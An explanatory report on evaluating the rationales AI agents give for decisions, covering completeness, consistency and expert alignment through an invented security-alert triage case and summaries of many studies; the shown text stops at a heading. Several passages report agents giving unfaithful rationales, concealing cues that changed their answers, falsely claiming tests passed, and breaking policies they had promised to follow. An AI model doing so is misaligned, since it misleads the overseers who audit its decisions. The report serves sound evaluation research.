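# Judging AI agents by the reasons they give: completeness, consistency and agreement with experts

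## What an agent's rationale is and what it can be checked against

An AI agent is a program, built around a large language model, that works on a task in steps. It calls tools such as a search engine or a database, reads what comes back and decides what to do next. Agents rebook flights, answer questions by searching the web and sort security warnings. Many of these tasks end in a decision that a person may later want to understand. Because the model produces text, the agent can also state in plain language why it made that decision. This statement is its rationale, and the decision is the verdict.

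An agent's rationale is generated by the same process as its verdict, even though it reads like testimony. In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) argue that a model explaining its answer has no access to the internal process that produced it (people misreport their reasons too). To judge a rationale, a reader therefore has to compare it with something else. Depending on the purpose, that could be the evidence in the case, an expert's reasons or a record of what the agent did. These comparisons measure different things, so a rationale that scores well on one may not score well on another.

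### The loop of thought, action and observation

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) described a pattern that many agents still follow. The model writes a thought, such as "I should check where this user normally signs in", then takes an action, usually a tool call. The environment returns an observation, such as a list of past sign-ins. All of this is added to the context, the text from which the model produces its next step, and the loop repeats until the agent gives its final answer.

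At step t, the agent's context is c_t = (o_1, a_1, …, a_{t−1}, o_t), where each o is an observation and each a is an action. The agent draws its next action from a distribution π(a_t | c_t). Yao and colleagues expanded the set of possible actions to include any piece of language. These verbal actions are called thoughts. A thought does not change the outside world or produce an observation. It only adds to the context, so c_{t+1} is c_t plus the thought. The thought is part of the model's input at the next step, so it can influence what follows, but nothing in the design ensures that it will.

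Yao and colleagues saw an advantage in letting people inspect these traces to see the basis of the agent's actions. Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *From Features to Actions*, caution that the traces are self-reports and can differ from what drove the behaviour, especially when tool results or stored memory dominate the later steps. They want each stated intention compared with the matching tool call and its output. That requires an execution log, a record of the agent's calls and their results that the surrounding software keeps independently of anything the agent writes.

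Newer models have the loop built in. OpenAI's developer documentation page *Reasoning models* describes models that think between tool calls, and Anthropic documents the same for its Claude models. Before answering, such a model writes step-by-step text that researchers call reasoning text, or chain of thought. Outside readers can't always see it. Anthropic's interface returns only a summary, and on many models only if the developer asks, so an auditor may be reading a summary of the model's own account of its reasoning.

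### Before, with or after the decision

An agent can give a rationale at any of three points, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) defines each formally. Here x is the case, y is the verdict and z is the rationale.

- **Before.** The model draws the rationale from p(z | x) and then the verdict from p(y | x, z). Reasoning text has this form.
- **With.** The model produces both from one joint distribution, p(z, y | x).
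- **After.** The model draws the verdict from p(y | x) and then the rationale from p(z | x, y). The verdict is now part of what the rationale has to fit.

A single agent run can produce reasons in the thoughts before each tool call, in a field beside the verdict in the final report, and in a later reply to a colleague's question.

The order of the rationale and the verdict matters because a cause has to come before its effect. *The Probabilities Also Matter* (2024) uses "explanatory" faithfulness to mean that an explanation reflects how the model decided, and "causal" faithfulness to mean that the prediction also depends on the written reasoning. Only text written before the verdict can be causally faithful, though text written afterward may still accurately report how the model decided. Reasoning that comes first may also have no influence, since the model might have given the same answer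 without it.

A rationale written in the same output as the verdict still comes before or after it, because a language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. If the report form puts the verdict field above the field for reasons, the reasons in that field were written too late to affect the verdict.

### Why people read rationales

One purpose of an agent's rationale is to let people audit its decisions. A person who works alongside an agent remembers what happened and can reconstruct the decision. Vispute and Kadam (2026), in *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents*, observe that no one can do this when an agent runs alone, so the only evidence is what the infrastructure records. Herrewijnen and colleagues add that regulators and the people affected by a decision may need the reasons to contest it.

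People also read rationales to catch errors. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) describes language models as attractive for security work because they can state reasons grounded in evidence, which an analyst can inspect and override. Rationales also matter for trust in the wider sense, which Sun describes as the user's decision whether and how to rely on the model's output.

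What a rationale has to provide depends on which of these purposes it serves. Someone looking for errors can use reasons that played no part in the agent's decision, as long as they point to evidence worth checking. An auditor who has to establish why the agent acted needs the reasons that led to the decision. Trust is closer to audit than it seems, because a person who relies on an agent uses its reasons in one case to predict how it will act in the next.

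### An invented case

Alert triage is a convenient example. A security operations centre, the team that watches an organisation's computers for attacks, receives far more automatic alerts than people can study, and most are harmless. At the first stage, a person or an agent either closes each alert or escalates it to an analyst for deeper investigation. Tsegai and colleagues explain that a closed alert may get no further look, so a real attack can continue undetected, while needless escalation wastes analysts' time.

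The case that follows is invented. An agent receives an alert about an employee's account. Five facts in the record bear on the verdict:

1. The account signed in from abroad forty minutes after a sign-in at home.
2. An hour earlier, someone had reset its second login factor, the extra check that backs up the password.
3. The mailbox has a new mail-forwarding rule.
4. The account can approve payments.
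5. The device is the user's registered laptop, which counts against an attack.

The agent escalates the alert, and its rationale cites the two sign-ins, "suspicious mailbox activity", and the time, 3 a.m. An expert who looks at the same alert cites facts 1 to 4. The agent's log shows that it never opened the mailbox record. The phrase "suspicious mailbox activity" appears in the alert's title.

A verdict with a brief rationale is at least a realistic format. In *CORTEX* (2025), cooperating triage agents report both for each alert, and the rationale must rest on evidence they fetched.

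### Completeness, consistency and expert alignment

Completeness is how much of what a rationale should mention it does mention. Measuring it requires a list of what should be mentioned, and the score depends on whose list is used. The agent leaves out the reset and the payment rights, which are among the expert's four reasons. The expert's rationale is also incomplete if the list is the five facts in the record, because it leaves out the registered laptop. Someone also has to judge whether "suspicious mailbox activity" counts as a mention of fact 3. *Rethinking Human Preference Evaluation of LLM Rationales* (Li, Ganti and colleagues, 2025) defines completeness as explaining "all necessary steps/evidence", which leaves open who decides what is necessary. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a review of how researchers evaluate explainable AI, uses the word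 quite differently, to mean how much of the model the explanation explains.

A complete rationale can still misreport how the agent made its decision. Suppose the agent had listed all five facts, but actually escalates any alert with "suspicious" in its title. The reader would have all the evidence but wouldn't know the rule the agent used.

Consistency is the absence of contradiction. The sentences of a rationale can contradict each other or contradict the verdict, as when an agent writes that the travel was routine and the device trusted, but escalates. The verdict can also contradict the action, as when the agent writes "escalate" but calls the tool that closes the ticket. Li and colleagues list separately whether a rationale contradicts the source material. In the invented case, the agent does well on all the internal checks, since its reasons suggest an attack, its verdict matches them,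 and it did escalate.

A different agent might have learned to escalate every alert about an account that can approve payments, but mention only the two sign-ins in its rationale. That rationale would be coherent but would omit the fact that decided the case. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023) argues more generally that many tests described as measuring faithfulness check only whether a model's outputs agree with one another, not how the explanation connects to the computation behind the answer.

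Expert alignment is how closely the stated reasons match those that specialists give or accept for the same case. Specialists may accept reasons they did not give. The expert here did not mention the hour, but might well accept it as a reason after reading the agent's report. Experts also disagree with each other, and Herrewijnen and colleagues warn that comparison with a single reference explanation reduces several valid views to one standard. They also ask that studies consider who is judging, because technical vocabulary may convince a layperson of reasoning that a doctor would recognize as flawed.

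Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, describe a design that can produce a rationale that matches the experts' but is still unfaithful. One model makes decisions, and a second component, trained on human-written explanations, generates text to justify them. If that component had learned from analysts' old tickets, it could write up facts 1 to 4 much as the expert does, regardless of what led the model to its verdict.

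### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg mainly wanted to distinguish two properties that researchers often treated as one. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the reasoning process that produced the model's decision. A related paper, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), states that an explanation can be plausible whether or not it is faithful and whether or not the model was right.

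In their example of the danger, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, takes the accompanying explanation for the model's reasoning, and acts on it. They write that a convincing but false explanation may be the worst case, because one that looked like nonsense would have alerted the judge.

Because faithfulness differs from plausibility, Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement of an explanation's quality should play no part in measuring faithfulness. A person who could tell whether the explanation was faithful would already have to know how the model reached its decision, and would not need the explanation. Ratings by people, even experts, measure plausibility. Nor does an explanation's usefulness show that it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it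 is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers that came with highlighted words, and their decisions would improve, although the highlights bore no relation to how the model had reached its answers.

Expert alignment still has value. An analyst deciding whether an alert deserves attention wants good reasons, and the expert's reasons are the obvious standard for those. A faithful rationale can also give a bad reason. For example, "I escalated because the title said suspicious" might be faithful, but it would not satisfy a security team.

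The log doesn't settle whether the agent's rationale in the invented case is unfaithful. It shows that the agent had not looked at the mailbox when it wrote about mailbox activity, and that fact 3 made the phrase true by luck. But it doesn't show whether the title drove the verdict or only supplied a phrase for a verdict that the sign-ins had already fixed. Vispute and Kadam give a pair of runs with the same difficulty. Two agents investigating a database failure make identical tool calls to check the same network listener, but with different intentions. The first is working through every layer in order, while the second is following up on a telltale code it noticed in the error message.

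Some papers define "faithfulness" as something that can be checked against a log. Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces*, call an explanation faithful at the trace level if it accurately reflects the recorded behaviour. Under Li and colleagues' definition, an explanation can be supported by either the model's actual computation or the evidence provided. Under either definition, a rationale could score well and still leave out the cause of the verdict.

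Researchers can't directly check a rationale against the true cause of an agent's decision. Sun notes that they have to use proxies, each with its own assumptions. They test for something that should hold if the rationale is faithful. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), for example, starts from the principle that reading a faithful explanation should make someone better at predicting the model's answers to similar cases, a property known as simulatability. Jacovi and Goldberg would also drop the yes-or-no verdict on faithfulness. Any explanation simplifies the process it describes, so a critic can always find inputs on which it fails. It is more useful to ask how faithful the explanations are for a given model, task and range of cases.

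| Kind of test | What it compares the rationale with | In the invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness check | A stated list of what should appear | Which of the five facts does it mention? |
| Consistency check | Its own sentences, the verdict and the action | Do the reasons support escalation, and did the agent escalate? |
| Comparison with experts | Reasons that specialists give or accept | How well does it match facts 1 to 4? |
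| Comparison with the log | The record of tool calls and results | Did the agent open the mailbox record? |
| Counterfactual experiment | Verdicts on copies of the case with something changed | Does the agent still escalate under a neutral title? |
| Intervention on the reasoning text or the model | The verdict after an edit, or the model's internal activity | Does deleting the thought about the hour alter the verdict? |
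| Prediction test | The agent's answers on related cases | Can a reader foresee the verdict if both sign-ins were at home? |

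## Measuring completeness against a list of what should be mentioned

Once someone has listed what a rationale ought to mention, its completeness score is a simple fraction:

completeness = items covered / items listed.

In the invented alert case, the list could be the five facts in the record. A lenient checker who accepts "suspicious mailbox activity" as a mention of the forwarding rule gives the agent 2/5 = 0.4. A strict checker who credits only the sign-ins gives it 1/5 = 0.2, so one judgement about a vague phrase halves the score. Mentioning the time of night doesn't change the score because it isn't on the list.

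The hard part of this method is making the list, since the score is easy to calculate from it. Researchers can ask experts to write the list, or derive it from the task's requirements, the evidence in the record, or features of the case that help predict the right answer. The meaning of a low score depends on the source. The agent may have skipped part of the job if the list came from the requirements, ignored available evidence if it came from the record, or left out a fact that usually matters in such cases if it came from predictive features.

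### What the task requires

Programming suits the first approach because the task description already states what the program has to do. Xue, Uddin and Wang (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Reasoning Steps in Thinking Code LLMs*, took 100 tasks from BigCodeBench, a collection of 1,140 practical Python exercises. For each task, they had six models write out their reasoning in numbered steps and then write the code. Then 21 graduate students judged the 600 resulting reasoning texts, with three students to each task. To measure completeness, a student listed the requirements in the task description and marked each one as addressed only if the reasoning explicitly committed to it.

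In Xue and colleagues' worked example, the program has to generate a random string within certain length limits, use a given set of letters, compute a similarity score and return the results as a tuple (an ordered group of values). The model's steps cover everything except the tuple. That is three requirements out of four, or 0.75, but the paper gives the score as 4/5 = 0.8. The slip is small, but it shows that the score depends on how the checker divides the task into requirements. "Use these letters", for example, could be an item of its own or part of the first one.

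The average scores were high. The models date from late 2024 to mid-2025, so the figures describe an older generation.

| Model | Completeness | Solved, ordinary tasks | Solved, hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 0.994 | 41.86% | 28.57% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.989 | 37.21% | 14.29% |
| o3-mini | 0.977 | 55.81% | 35.70% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.958 | 29.07% | 21.43% |
| QwQ | 0.903 | 39.53% | 28.57% |
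| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.830 | 27.91% | 14.29% |

Even so, 44.5% of the 600 texts had some completeness problem, compared with 33.5% that had superfluous steps and 7.5% that had breaks in logic. This is compatible with the high averages, partly because one missed item is enough to flag a text. The students also looked for edge cases, unusual inputs that a program should handle, such as an empty file. Task descriptions often don't mention these, and 32.17% of the texts didn't address them. In one task, the program had to correlate students' scores with their grades. The model's plan covered the conversion, the ranking and the calculation, but not the possibility of a missing column or a score that wasn't a number. Whether that plan is complete depends on whether the list includes checks that a careful programmer would add without being asked.

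A plan that named every requirement also did not guarantee a working program. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.989 for completeness but solved only two of the 14 hard tasks. Across models, completeness was weakly correlated with failure, with a rank correlation of −0.219 on the hard tasks and −0.096 on the others. A correlation of −1 would mean that failure always fell as completeness rose.

For a security team, the equivalent of the task description is its triage procedure, with steps such as looking up where the user normally signs in, checking the second login factor and stating how urgent the alert is. The team can apply this list to any alert because it is written in advance, but for the same reason it can't include the unexpected detail that decides a particular case.

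### What the evidence contains

A list drawn from the record is specific to the case, but a real record may hold thousands of entries, and someone has to decide which ones matter. In *Design Principles for the Construction of a Benchmark Evaluating Security Operation Capabilities*, Cai, DeStefano and colleagues (2026) avoid a full count by having graders place each rationale on a coarse scale. Their SOC-bench is a design for five tasks based on the 2021 ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, and has no model results yet.

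In one task, the agent recommends every half hour how to contain the attack, for example by disconnecting a machine, and gives its reasons. Reasoning and evidence are worth up to 40 of the 100 points at each stage:

- 40 points if the reasoning is clear, logical and fully supported by the data
- 20 points if it is incomplete or partly unsupported
- −20 points if it is unclear, illogical or unsupported

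The agent has to explain why the action is worth the disruption, describe the current situation with concrete evidence such as log records, and predict what would happen if nobody acted. This is also a list, but its items are parts of an argument rather than individual facts.

Cai and colleagues score answers to an early detection task from 0 to 3. A correct conclusion with a proper justification, normally at least two concrete pieces of evidence, gets 3. A correct conclusion that lacks one key element of its justification gets 2, a plausible but vague answer gets 1, and a wrong or unjustified one gets 0. A thorough argument for the wrong conclusion therefore gets 0. That may be fair to the agent, but someone who sees only the score can't tell whether the agent missed the evidence or misread it. Counting evidence is also awkward, because the two sign-ins in the alert case are one fact on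 the list of five but two log entries, so they might pass as two pieces of evidence.

A rationale can also mention the evidence without explaining how it leads to the verdict. In *LLMs, You Can Evaluate It!*, Okada, Oba and Yanai (2026) tested whether evaluators notice when that explanation is missing. Their system, MESSALA, uses a language model to grade security reports against a checklist they compiled from 13 public guidelines and interviews with 15 practitioners. For the test, they damaged good reports in known ways. In one kind of damage, they kept the conclusion and the observed facts but removed the assumptions, the standards of comparison and the sentences that connected the facts to the conclusion. They also replaced words such as "because" with vaguer ones and stated the conclusion confidently.

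The researchers read the language-model evaluators' comments to see whether they identified the damage. MESSALA's comments did so at least partly for 10 of the 12 reports with the explanation removed, and for 38 of the 44 damaged reports overall. Comments from a simpler prompt that only applied the checklist did so for 31 of the 44. The difference was larger when counting only comments that identified the damage clearly, with 29 for MESSALA and 16 for the simpler prompt.

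One damaged report named the devices involved and their known vulnerabilities, then concluded that the alert was harmless without explaining what had triggered it. Under the simpler prompt, the model judged the report sufficient on that point because it discussed the devices and vulnerabilities. MESSALA first breaks each checklist question into points specific to the report, so mentioning the subject isn't enough. If a report attributes the alert to maintenance work, for example, the model has to check whether the report describes the work and whether its timing fits the alert. All 44 reports were defective, so these counts don't show how often MESSALA would criticize a sound one. An analyst who reviewed some of its other comments thought it sometimes overstated minor issues.

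In the basic formula, "covered" could mean that the rationale names a fact or that it explains why the fact matters. Under the second meaning, the agent in the alert case may score zero, because it cites the two sign-ins but doesn't add that forty minutes is rarely long enough to travel abroad.

*Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response*, an older study by Kramer, Rosique and colleagues (2025), gives an idea of how often generated security texts have left out important evidence. It ran from July to December 2024 with 18 Google security analysts, 50 real incidents and Gemini 1.5 Flash, a model several generations behind today's. The model wrote incident summaries rather than justifications of a verdict, but both can be checked for omissions. Analysts read the investigation file and compared the model's summary with one a colleague had written at the time. In 73 of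 211 comparisons (35%), they said the model's summary lacked important details. For malware incidents, the figure was 26 of 42.

These numbers are weak evidence about current models, and the prompt made omissions likely by asking for two to three sentences without technical words. The colleagues' summaries had gaps too. In 87 comparisons (41%), analysts praised the model's version for details that made it more complete. Kramer et al. gave the analysts general criteria but no list of facts for each incident, so each analyst had to decide what a complete summary would contain.

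### What predicts the answer

A statistical model can also supply the list. Patil (2025), in *Framework for Machine Evaluation of Reasoning Completeness in Large Language Models*, does this for text classification, where a model sorts texts into categories. The method, RACE, checks whether a language model's rationale mentions the words that a much simpler model finds most informative. It works as follows:

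1. The language model, DeepSeek-R1, reads text i, chooses a category and writes a rationale r_i.
2. Patil trains a logistic regression on the same dataset. This simple model gives every word and two-word phrase a weight for each category. A positive weight makes the category more likely, and a negative weight makes it less likely.
3. For each text, RACE takes the five features (words or phrases) with the most influence on the predicted category. Those with positive weights form the supporting set S_i, and those with negative weights form the contradicting set C_i.
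4. A matcher m(f, r_i) returns 1 if feature f appears in the rationale and 0 if it doesn't. There are three versions. The exact matcher looks for the same string, the token-aware matcher ignores capitals, punctuation and grammatical endings, and the edit-distance matcher tolerates a few changed characters.
5. For a set T, which is either S_i or C_i, coverage is cov(i, T) = (1/|T|) Σ m(f, r_i), with the sum running over the features f in T.

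The last step applies the basic completeness formula once to the supporting words and once to the contradicting ones. Suppose a text describes a music album, its supporting words are "album", "band", "released" and "studio", and its contradicting word is "company". A rationale that mentions "album" and "released" has a support coverage of 2/4 = 0.5 and a contradiction coverage of 0/1 = 0. With sets this small, one word can change the result a lot, and the formula is undefined if a set is empty.

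Patil ran RACE on encyclopedia descriptions (Wiki Ontology, 15 categories), news stories (AG News, 4 categories), film reviews (IMDB, 2 categories) and comments labelled with emotions (GoEmotions, 27 emotions plus a neutral category). The averages below come from the first version of the paper and use the token-aware matcher. "Right" and "wrong" refer to the language model's choice of category.

| Dataset | Support, right | Support, wrong | Contradiction, right | Contradiction, wrong |
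|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiki Ontology | 0.515 | 0.302 | 0.120 | 0.211 |
| AG News | 0.534 | 0.472 | 0.154 | 0.247 |
| IMDB | 0.227 | 0.196 | 0.156 | 0.172 |
| GoEmotions | 0.282 | 0.266 | 0.251 | 0.249 |

On Wiki Ontology, rationales for right answers mentioned about half the supporting words, while those for wrong answers mentioned under a third. Rationales for wrong answers also mentioned a larger share of the contradicting words. Patil combines the two measures by taking the right-minus-wrong difference in support coverage and subtracting the same difference in contradiction coverage. The score is 0.304 for Wiki Ontology (95% confidence interval 0.201 to 0.409) but only 0.014 for GoEmotions (−0.034 to 0.059), so the GoEmotions data are compatible with no effect. Exact matching raises the GoEmotions score to 0.047, but that interval also includes zero. The paper describes the pattern as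 robust across tasks, but the GoEmotions result doesn't support that claim.

Part of the Wiki Ontology gap may come from the texts. Those that the language model gets wrong are probably harder than average and may contain fewer telling words for a rationale to mention. The dataset also matters, because the word "album" is strong evidence that a text is about an album, whereas a comment's emotion often depends on the whole sentence, which five separate words can't capture.

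The edit-distance matcher raises support coverage for right answers on Wiki Ontology to 0.613, which Patil takes as a sign that rationales paraphrase the important words. But edit distance compares spelling, so it can match "release" with "released" but not "film" with "movie". A matcher also counts a word as covered even when the rationale rejects it, as "This is not about a company" does with "company".

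The main limit of the design is that the five features are the words that logistic regression relies on, and DeepSeek-R1 may have relied on something else. It might recognise the band in the album text from its training and need none of the listed words. A rationale that truthfully gave this reason would get a low RACE score, while one that picked out "album" and "released" because they make a sensible explanation would get a high one. High coverage shows that the rationale mentions words informative about the category, but not that the language model used them. Patil calls the comparison "useful but partial" and warns against treating word overlap as evidence of faithful reasoning. To find out what the language model used, researchers have to change the text and see whether its answer changes.

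A security team could apply the same method to alerts by training a logistic regression on old cases. Suppose the regression gave positive weights to facts 1 to 4 and a negative weight to the registered laptop. The agent's support coverage would then be 2/4 = 0.5, or 0.25 if the mailbox remark doesn't count, and its contradiction coverage would be 0. In Patil's results for Wiki Ontology, low contradiction coverage is associated with right answers, so not mentioning the laptop would look like a good sign, even though it counts as an omission under the list of five facts. An analyst checking the verdict would want to know about the laptop, because it is the only fact that counts against the verdict.

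### Long rationales and exhaustive lists

An agent could get full marks on any of these lists by copying out everything in the record. In the alert case, a rationale that only recites the five facts scores 5/5 without showing which ones mattered. RACE has the same weakness because it limits the list to five features but not the length of the rationale, and a longer rationale is more likely to contain them.

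Xue and colleagues score padding separately, using a measure they call efficiency: the number of essential steps divided by the total number of steps. In their example, the last of four steps is a checklist for verifying work already described, so the efficiency is 3/4 = 0.75. Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 0.796, and the other five models were all above 0.92.

Cai and colleagues deduct points instead. In a task on tracing the attack, the agent loses 2 points for each irrelevant data source, in a part worth 15. In another, on working out which files the attackers encrypted, it loses points for submitting too many claims. If the grader's budget is B claims and the agent submits C, the agent loses one point for every full B claims beyond the first 2B, or ⌊(C − 2B)/B⌋ points. With a budget of 20, it loses no points for 40 claims, one for 60 and two for 80. This is a mild deterrent, although false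 and unsupported claims carry their own penalties.

These deductions might not catch the agent that recites the five facts, since all five are relevant. Weighting the facts helps somewhat. Suppose the security team gives 3 points each to the sign-ins and the second-factor reset, 2 to the forwarding rule, and 1 each to the payment rights and the laptop. The original agent now scores 5/10, or 3/10 if the mailbox remark doesn't count. An agent that mentions only the payment rights and the laptop scores 2/10 instead of an unweighted 2/5, but one that recites all five facts still scores 10/10.

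Limiting the number of reasons removes that option. If the agent may give only two, it can score at most 6/10, by choosing the sign-ins and the reset, and the score now depends on whether it can pick out what matters. But a limit also forces the agent to leave out useful details. When Xue and colleagues had a model redo in four steps a task it had solved in seven, the shorter plan left out reading the input file and saving the result, and the program failed. The right limit depends on the reader. An analyst with a long queue of alerts may do best with two well-chosen reasons, while an auditor who reviews the case months later will probably want all five facts and some indication of how much each one counted.

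## Checking consistency between reasons, verdict and action

A consistency check compares one part of the agent's output with another. Unlike a completeness check, it therefore doesn't need a list of what the rationale should mention, and researchers can run it even where nobody knows the right answer. There are four such comparisons, and the examples in the table are mistakes that the alert-triage agent might make.

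| Comparison | Example of a failure | Common ways to score it |
|---|---|---|
| Rationale with itself | "The travel was routine" and, later, "the travel was impossible" | Word rules, or labels from human readers |
| Verdict with rationale | Every reason suggests a harmless alert, but the verdict is "escalate" | Labels such as consistent, contradiction or unclear |
| Action with verdict | The agent writes "escalate" but closes the ticket | An explicit decision tag, matched with the tool call |
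| Explanation with reasoning text | The reasoning text settles on the forwarding rule, but the note to the analyst cites only the sign-ins | Comparison of the two answers, or labels from a judge model |

A judge model is a language model that scores another model's text.

### Contradictions within the rationale

The method that takes the least work is to search the agent's reasoning for certain words or phrases. Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026), in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, gave agents a version of the marshmallow test, in which a child can eat one marshmallow now or wait and get two. At each of 20 steps, the agent either waited or ate. For runs that ended early, the researchers flagged the agent's last thought before eating as contradictory if it contained both a statement in favour of waiting, such as "better to wait", and one in favour of eating, such as "I'll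 eat".

The rule flagged a little over 1% of 13,780 thoughts. It flagged 0.43% of the quarter of thoughts with the fewest reasoning words (such as "because", "if" and "however") per hundred words, and 1.89% of the quarter with the most. The rate rose from 0.8% in the early steps to 2.8% in the late ones. Bogdanov and colleagues conclude that elaborate reasoning is not a sign of reliability.

The link between reasoning words and contradiction is weak, with a rank correlation of 0.040. One model, Devstral Small, had a contradiction rate of 4.6% and produced nearly a third of all flagged thoughts, so the pattern may partly reflect which model was writing. The rule also can't distinguish a contradiction from a decision that weighs both sides. "It would be better to wait, but I'm hungry, so I'll eat" is coherent, yet it matches both halves of the rule, and its "but" counts as a reasoning word.

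Human readers can make finer distinctions and follow an agent across steps. In *Understanding Software Engineering Agents*, Bouzenia and Pradel (2025) labelled how each thought related to the next in 120 runs of three bug-fixing agents. These are old systems, and RepairAgent used GPT-3.5. Consecutive thoughts contradicted each other in 1.4% of pairs for RepairAgent, 0.1% for OpenHands and none for AutoCodeRover. In one run, RepairAgent wrote that its fix had worked and all the tests had passed, then wrote at the next step that the bug was still there. A reader can tell from the contradiction that one of the statements was false, but needs the execution log to tell which.

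Some contradictions between steps result from good reasoning. Bouzenia and Pradel's example of the label is an agent that suspects function A, then places the error in function B because the error report points there. An investigator should change their mind on evidence like that. *The Patent Lottery* (2026), a study of language models that examine patent applications in stages, has a more useful criterion, under which a later conclusion fails only if it contradicts an earlier finding without a stated justification.

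### Whether the verdict follows from the reasons

Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, asked five models whether more than 1,400 short programs met their written requirements. Half the programs were correct and half were buggy. Each model answered YES or NO and explained its answer. GPT-4o then compared each explanation with its verdict, under instructions to ignore whether the code was right. It labelled each pair consistent, contradictory or unclear. Unclear meant that the explanation was too vague or mixed to support the verdict.

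GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash usually contradicted themselves in opposite ways. In 93% of its 61 contradictions, GPT-4o rejected code that its explanation favoured. In 88% of its 147, Gemini approved code despite describing faults in it. Someone who reads only Gemini's verdicts could therefore miss faults described in its explanations.

Jin and Chen also tried a longer prompt in which they requested corrected code. On MBPP, a collection of basic Python tasks, the number of contradictory or unclear explanations rose from 60 to 89 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 but fell from 141 to 97 for Gemini. With the longer prompt, models had to explain their answer only if it was NO, so the counts may cover different numbers of explanations. GPT-4o also judged its own explanations, which could have made its results look better than they were.

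An explanation can support its verdict even when the verdict is wrong. Under the longer prompt, GPT-4o rejected 451 correct MBPP programs, yet the judge found only 17 inconsistent explanations in that whole collection, so at least 434 of the mistaken rejections had explanations that the judge either accepted or never had to assess. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a benchmark for judge models, uses natural language inference, an automatic test of whether one text implies another, to find which verdict a rationale supports. When the judge models disagreed with the human label, 65.8% of their rationales still implied the verdict they had given, and the paper's human evaluation suggests that the true share is higher.

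The judge's instructions must define when an explanation supports a verdict. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), an explanation for a verdict that an answer meets a requirement must show that it meets every part, while an explanation for the opposite verdict needs only one missing or wrong part. Vague explanations fail. The same applies in alert triage, where one serious reason can justify escalation, but closing an alert requires an answer to every suspicious fact.

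In *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) check whether a reader could derive the decision from the rationale. Their models decide whether an image makes a persuasive case for a message such as "make coffee at home". Three annotators applied this check to a sample of rationales and reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.996, which measures agreement beyond chance and is 1 when agreement is perfect. GPT-5 then matched their majority labels with a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on the two classes) of 99.6%.

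These figures show that the test can be easy to apply, but the conditions were favourable. The annotators were three of the paper's authors, and the sample came from training data in which models were given a label and wrote a rationale for it. The annotators' kappa was only 0.680 on whether a rationale's claims matched the image, which, unlike derivability, requires interpreting a picture.

A judge that sees the verdict may read support for it into a vague rationale. *Many Paths to the Same Mistake* (2026) avoids this by removing the final answer from a student's flawed working on a mathematics problem. A model then has to continue the student's logic without correcting it, and the working passes if the model arrives at the student's wrong answer. To apply this to the alert, a team would delete "escalate" from the agent's report and ask a reader to supply the verdict.

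### Whether the action matches the verdict

Evaluators can compare an agent's verdict or stated intention with the tool call that follows. *When Agents Look the Same* (2026) has a judge model assign one of five labels: consistent, wrong tool, wrong parameters, omission (the agent announced a call but never made it) or hallucinated action (it made a call that nothing in the context explains). The judge must also allow for delay, because an agent that announces a search, thinks for another step and then searches has done what it said.

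Bouzenia and Pradel found few mismatches between agents' thoughts and actions, but they were more common in failed runs. OpenHands had a mismatch rate of 1.0% in successful runs and 3.5% in failed ones. For RepairAgent, 12 of 30 failed runs contained at least one mismatch, compared with 1 of 10 successful runs. Its failed runs were also longer, at about 40 steps compared with 22, which gave mismatches more chances to occur. In one case, RepairAgent had a plausible fix and set out to refine it, but submitted an empty fix instead. It continued until step 38, although the correct patch had been available at step 6.

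A statement may reveal less about an agent's action when the gap between them is longer. In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026), agents said beforehand how firmly they would comply with their policies, and every run scored at least 4 out of 5 for commitment. Under pressure, the agents then broke the policies in 2.9% to 6.2% of runs, depending on the model. Because every agent had promised to comply, an operator could not have used the promises to predict which runs would include a violation.

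### Whether the explanation matches the reasoning text

A model's reasoning text can also differ from the explanation it gives the user. *Is Long-to-Short a Free Lunch?* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) defines three such inconsistencies. Let t_r be the steps in the reasoning text, t_a the answer it reaches, c the explanation shown to the user and a the final answer.

- **Self-disagreement:** t_a ≠ a. The reasoning text arrives at one answer and the model gives another.
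- **Post-hoc rationalization:** t_a = a, but c is inconsistent with t_r. For example, the reasoning text contains a guess, while the explanation presents a confident derivation.
- **Withholding:** neither the reasoning text nor the explanation mentions a cue in the prompt that changed the answer.

An evaluator can score the first by comparing two answers, but scoring the second requires judging whether two arguments are the same. The third requires an experiment to establish that the cue mattered.

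Self-disagreement scores exceeded 0.3 for the two smallest models, which had 0.6 and 1.5 billion parameters (adjustable numbers inside the model). Yang and colleagues calculated the scores only on cases where a change in the setting or a misleading cue had already altered the model's answer, so the scores do not mean that these models contradicted their reasoning in 30% of all answers. They tested only small models, with at most 14 billion parameters.

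Explanations can also leave out ideas in the reasoning text. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers inserted hints into the reasoning text of three models, as if the models had written them. The hints changed answers. When asked for an explanation, the models failed to acknowledge the inserted reasoning in over 90% of the cases with the most extreme hints.

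Sometimes the reasoning text does not show how the model reached its answer. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) classified 697 incorrect attempts at a task with a whole-number answer. In 434 of them, the visible reasoning did not yield the number the model returned. In some, the model described a calculation without doing it, and in others it endorsed a number that had appeared before any counting began. Some of the texts were only summaries, so the full reasoning may have included the missing steps.

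### The poker study

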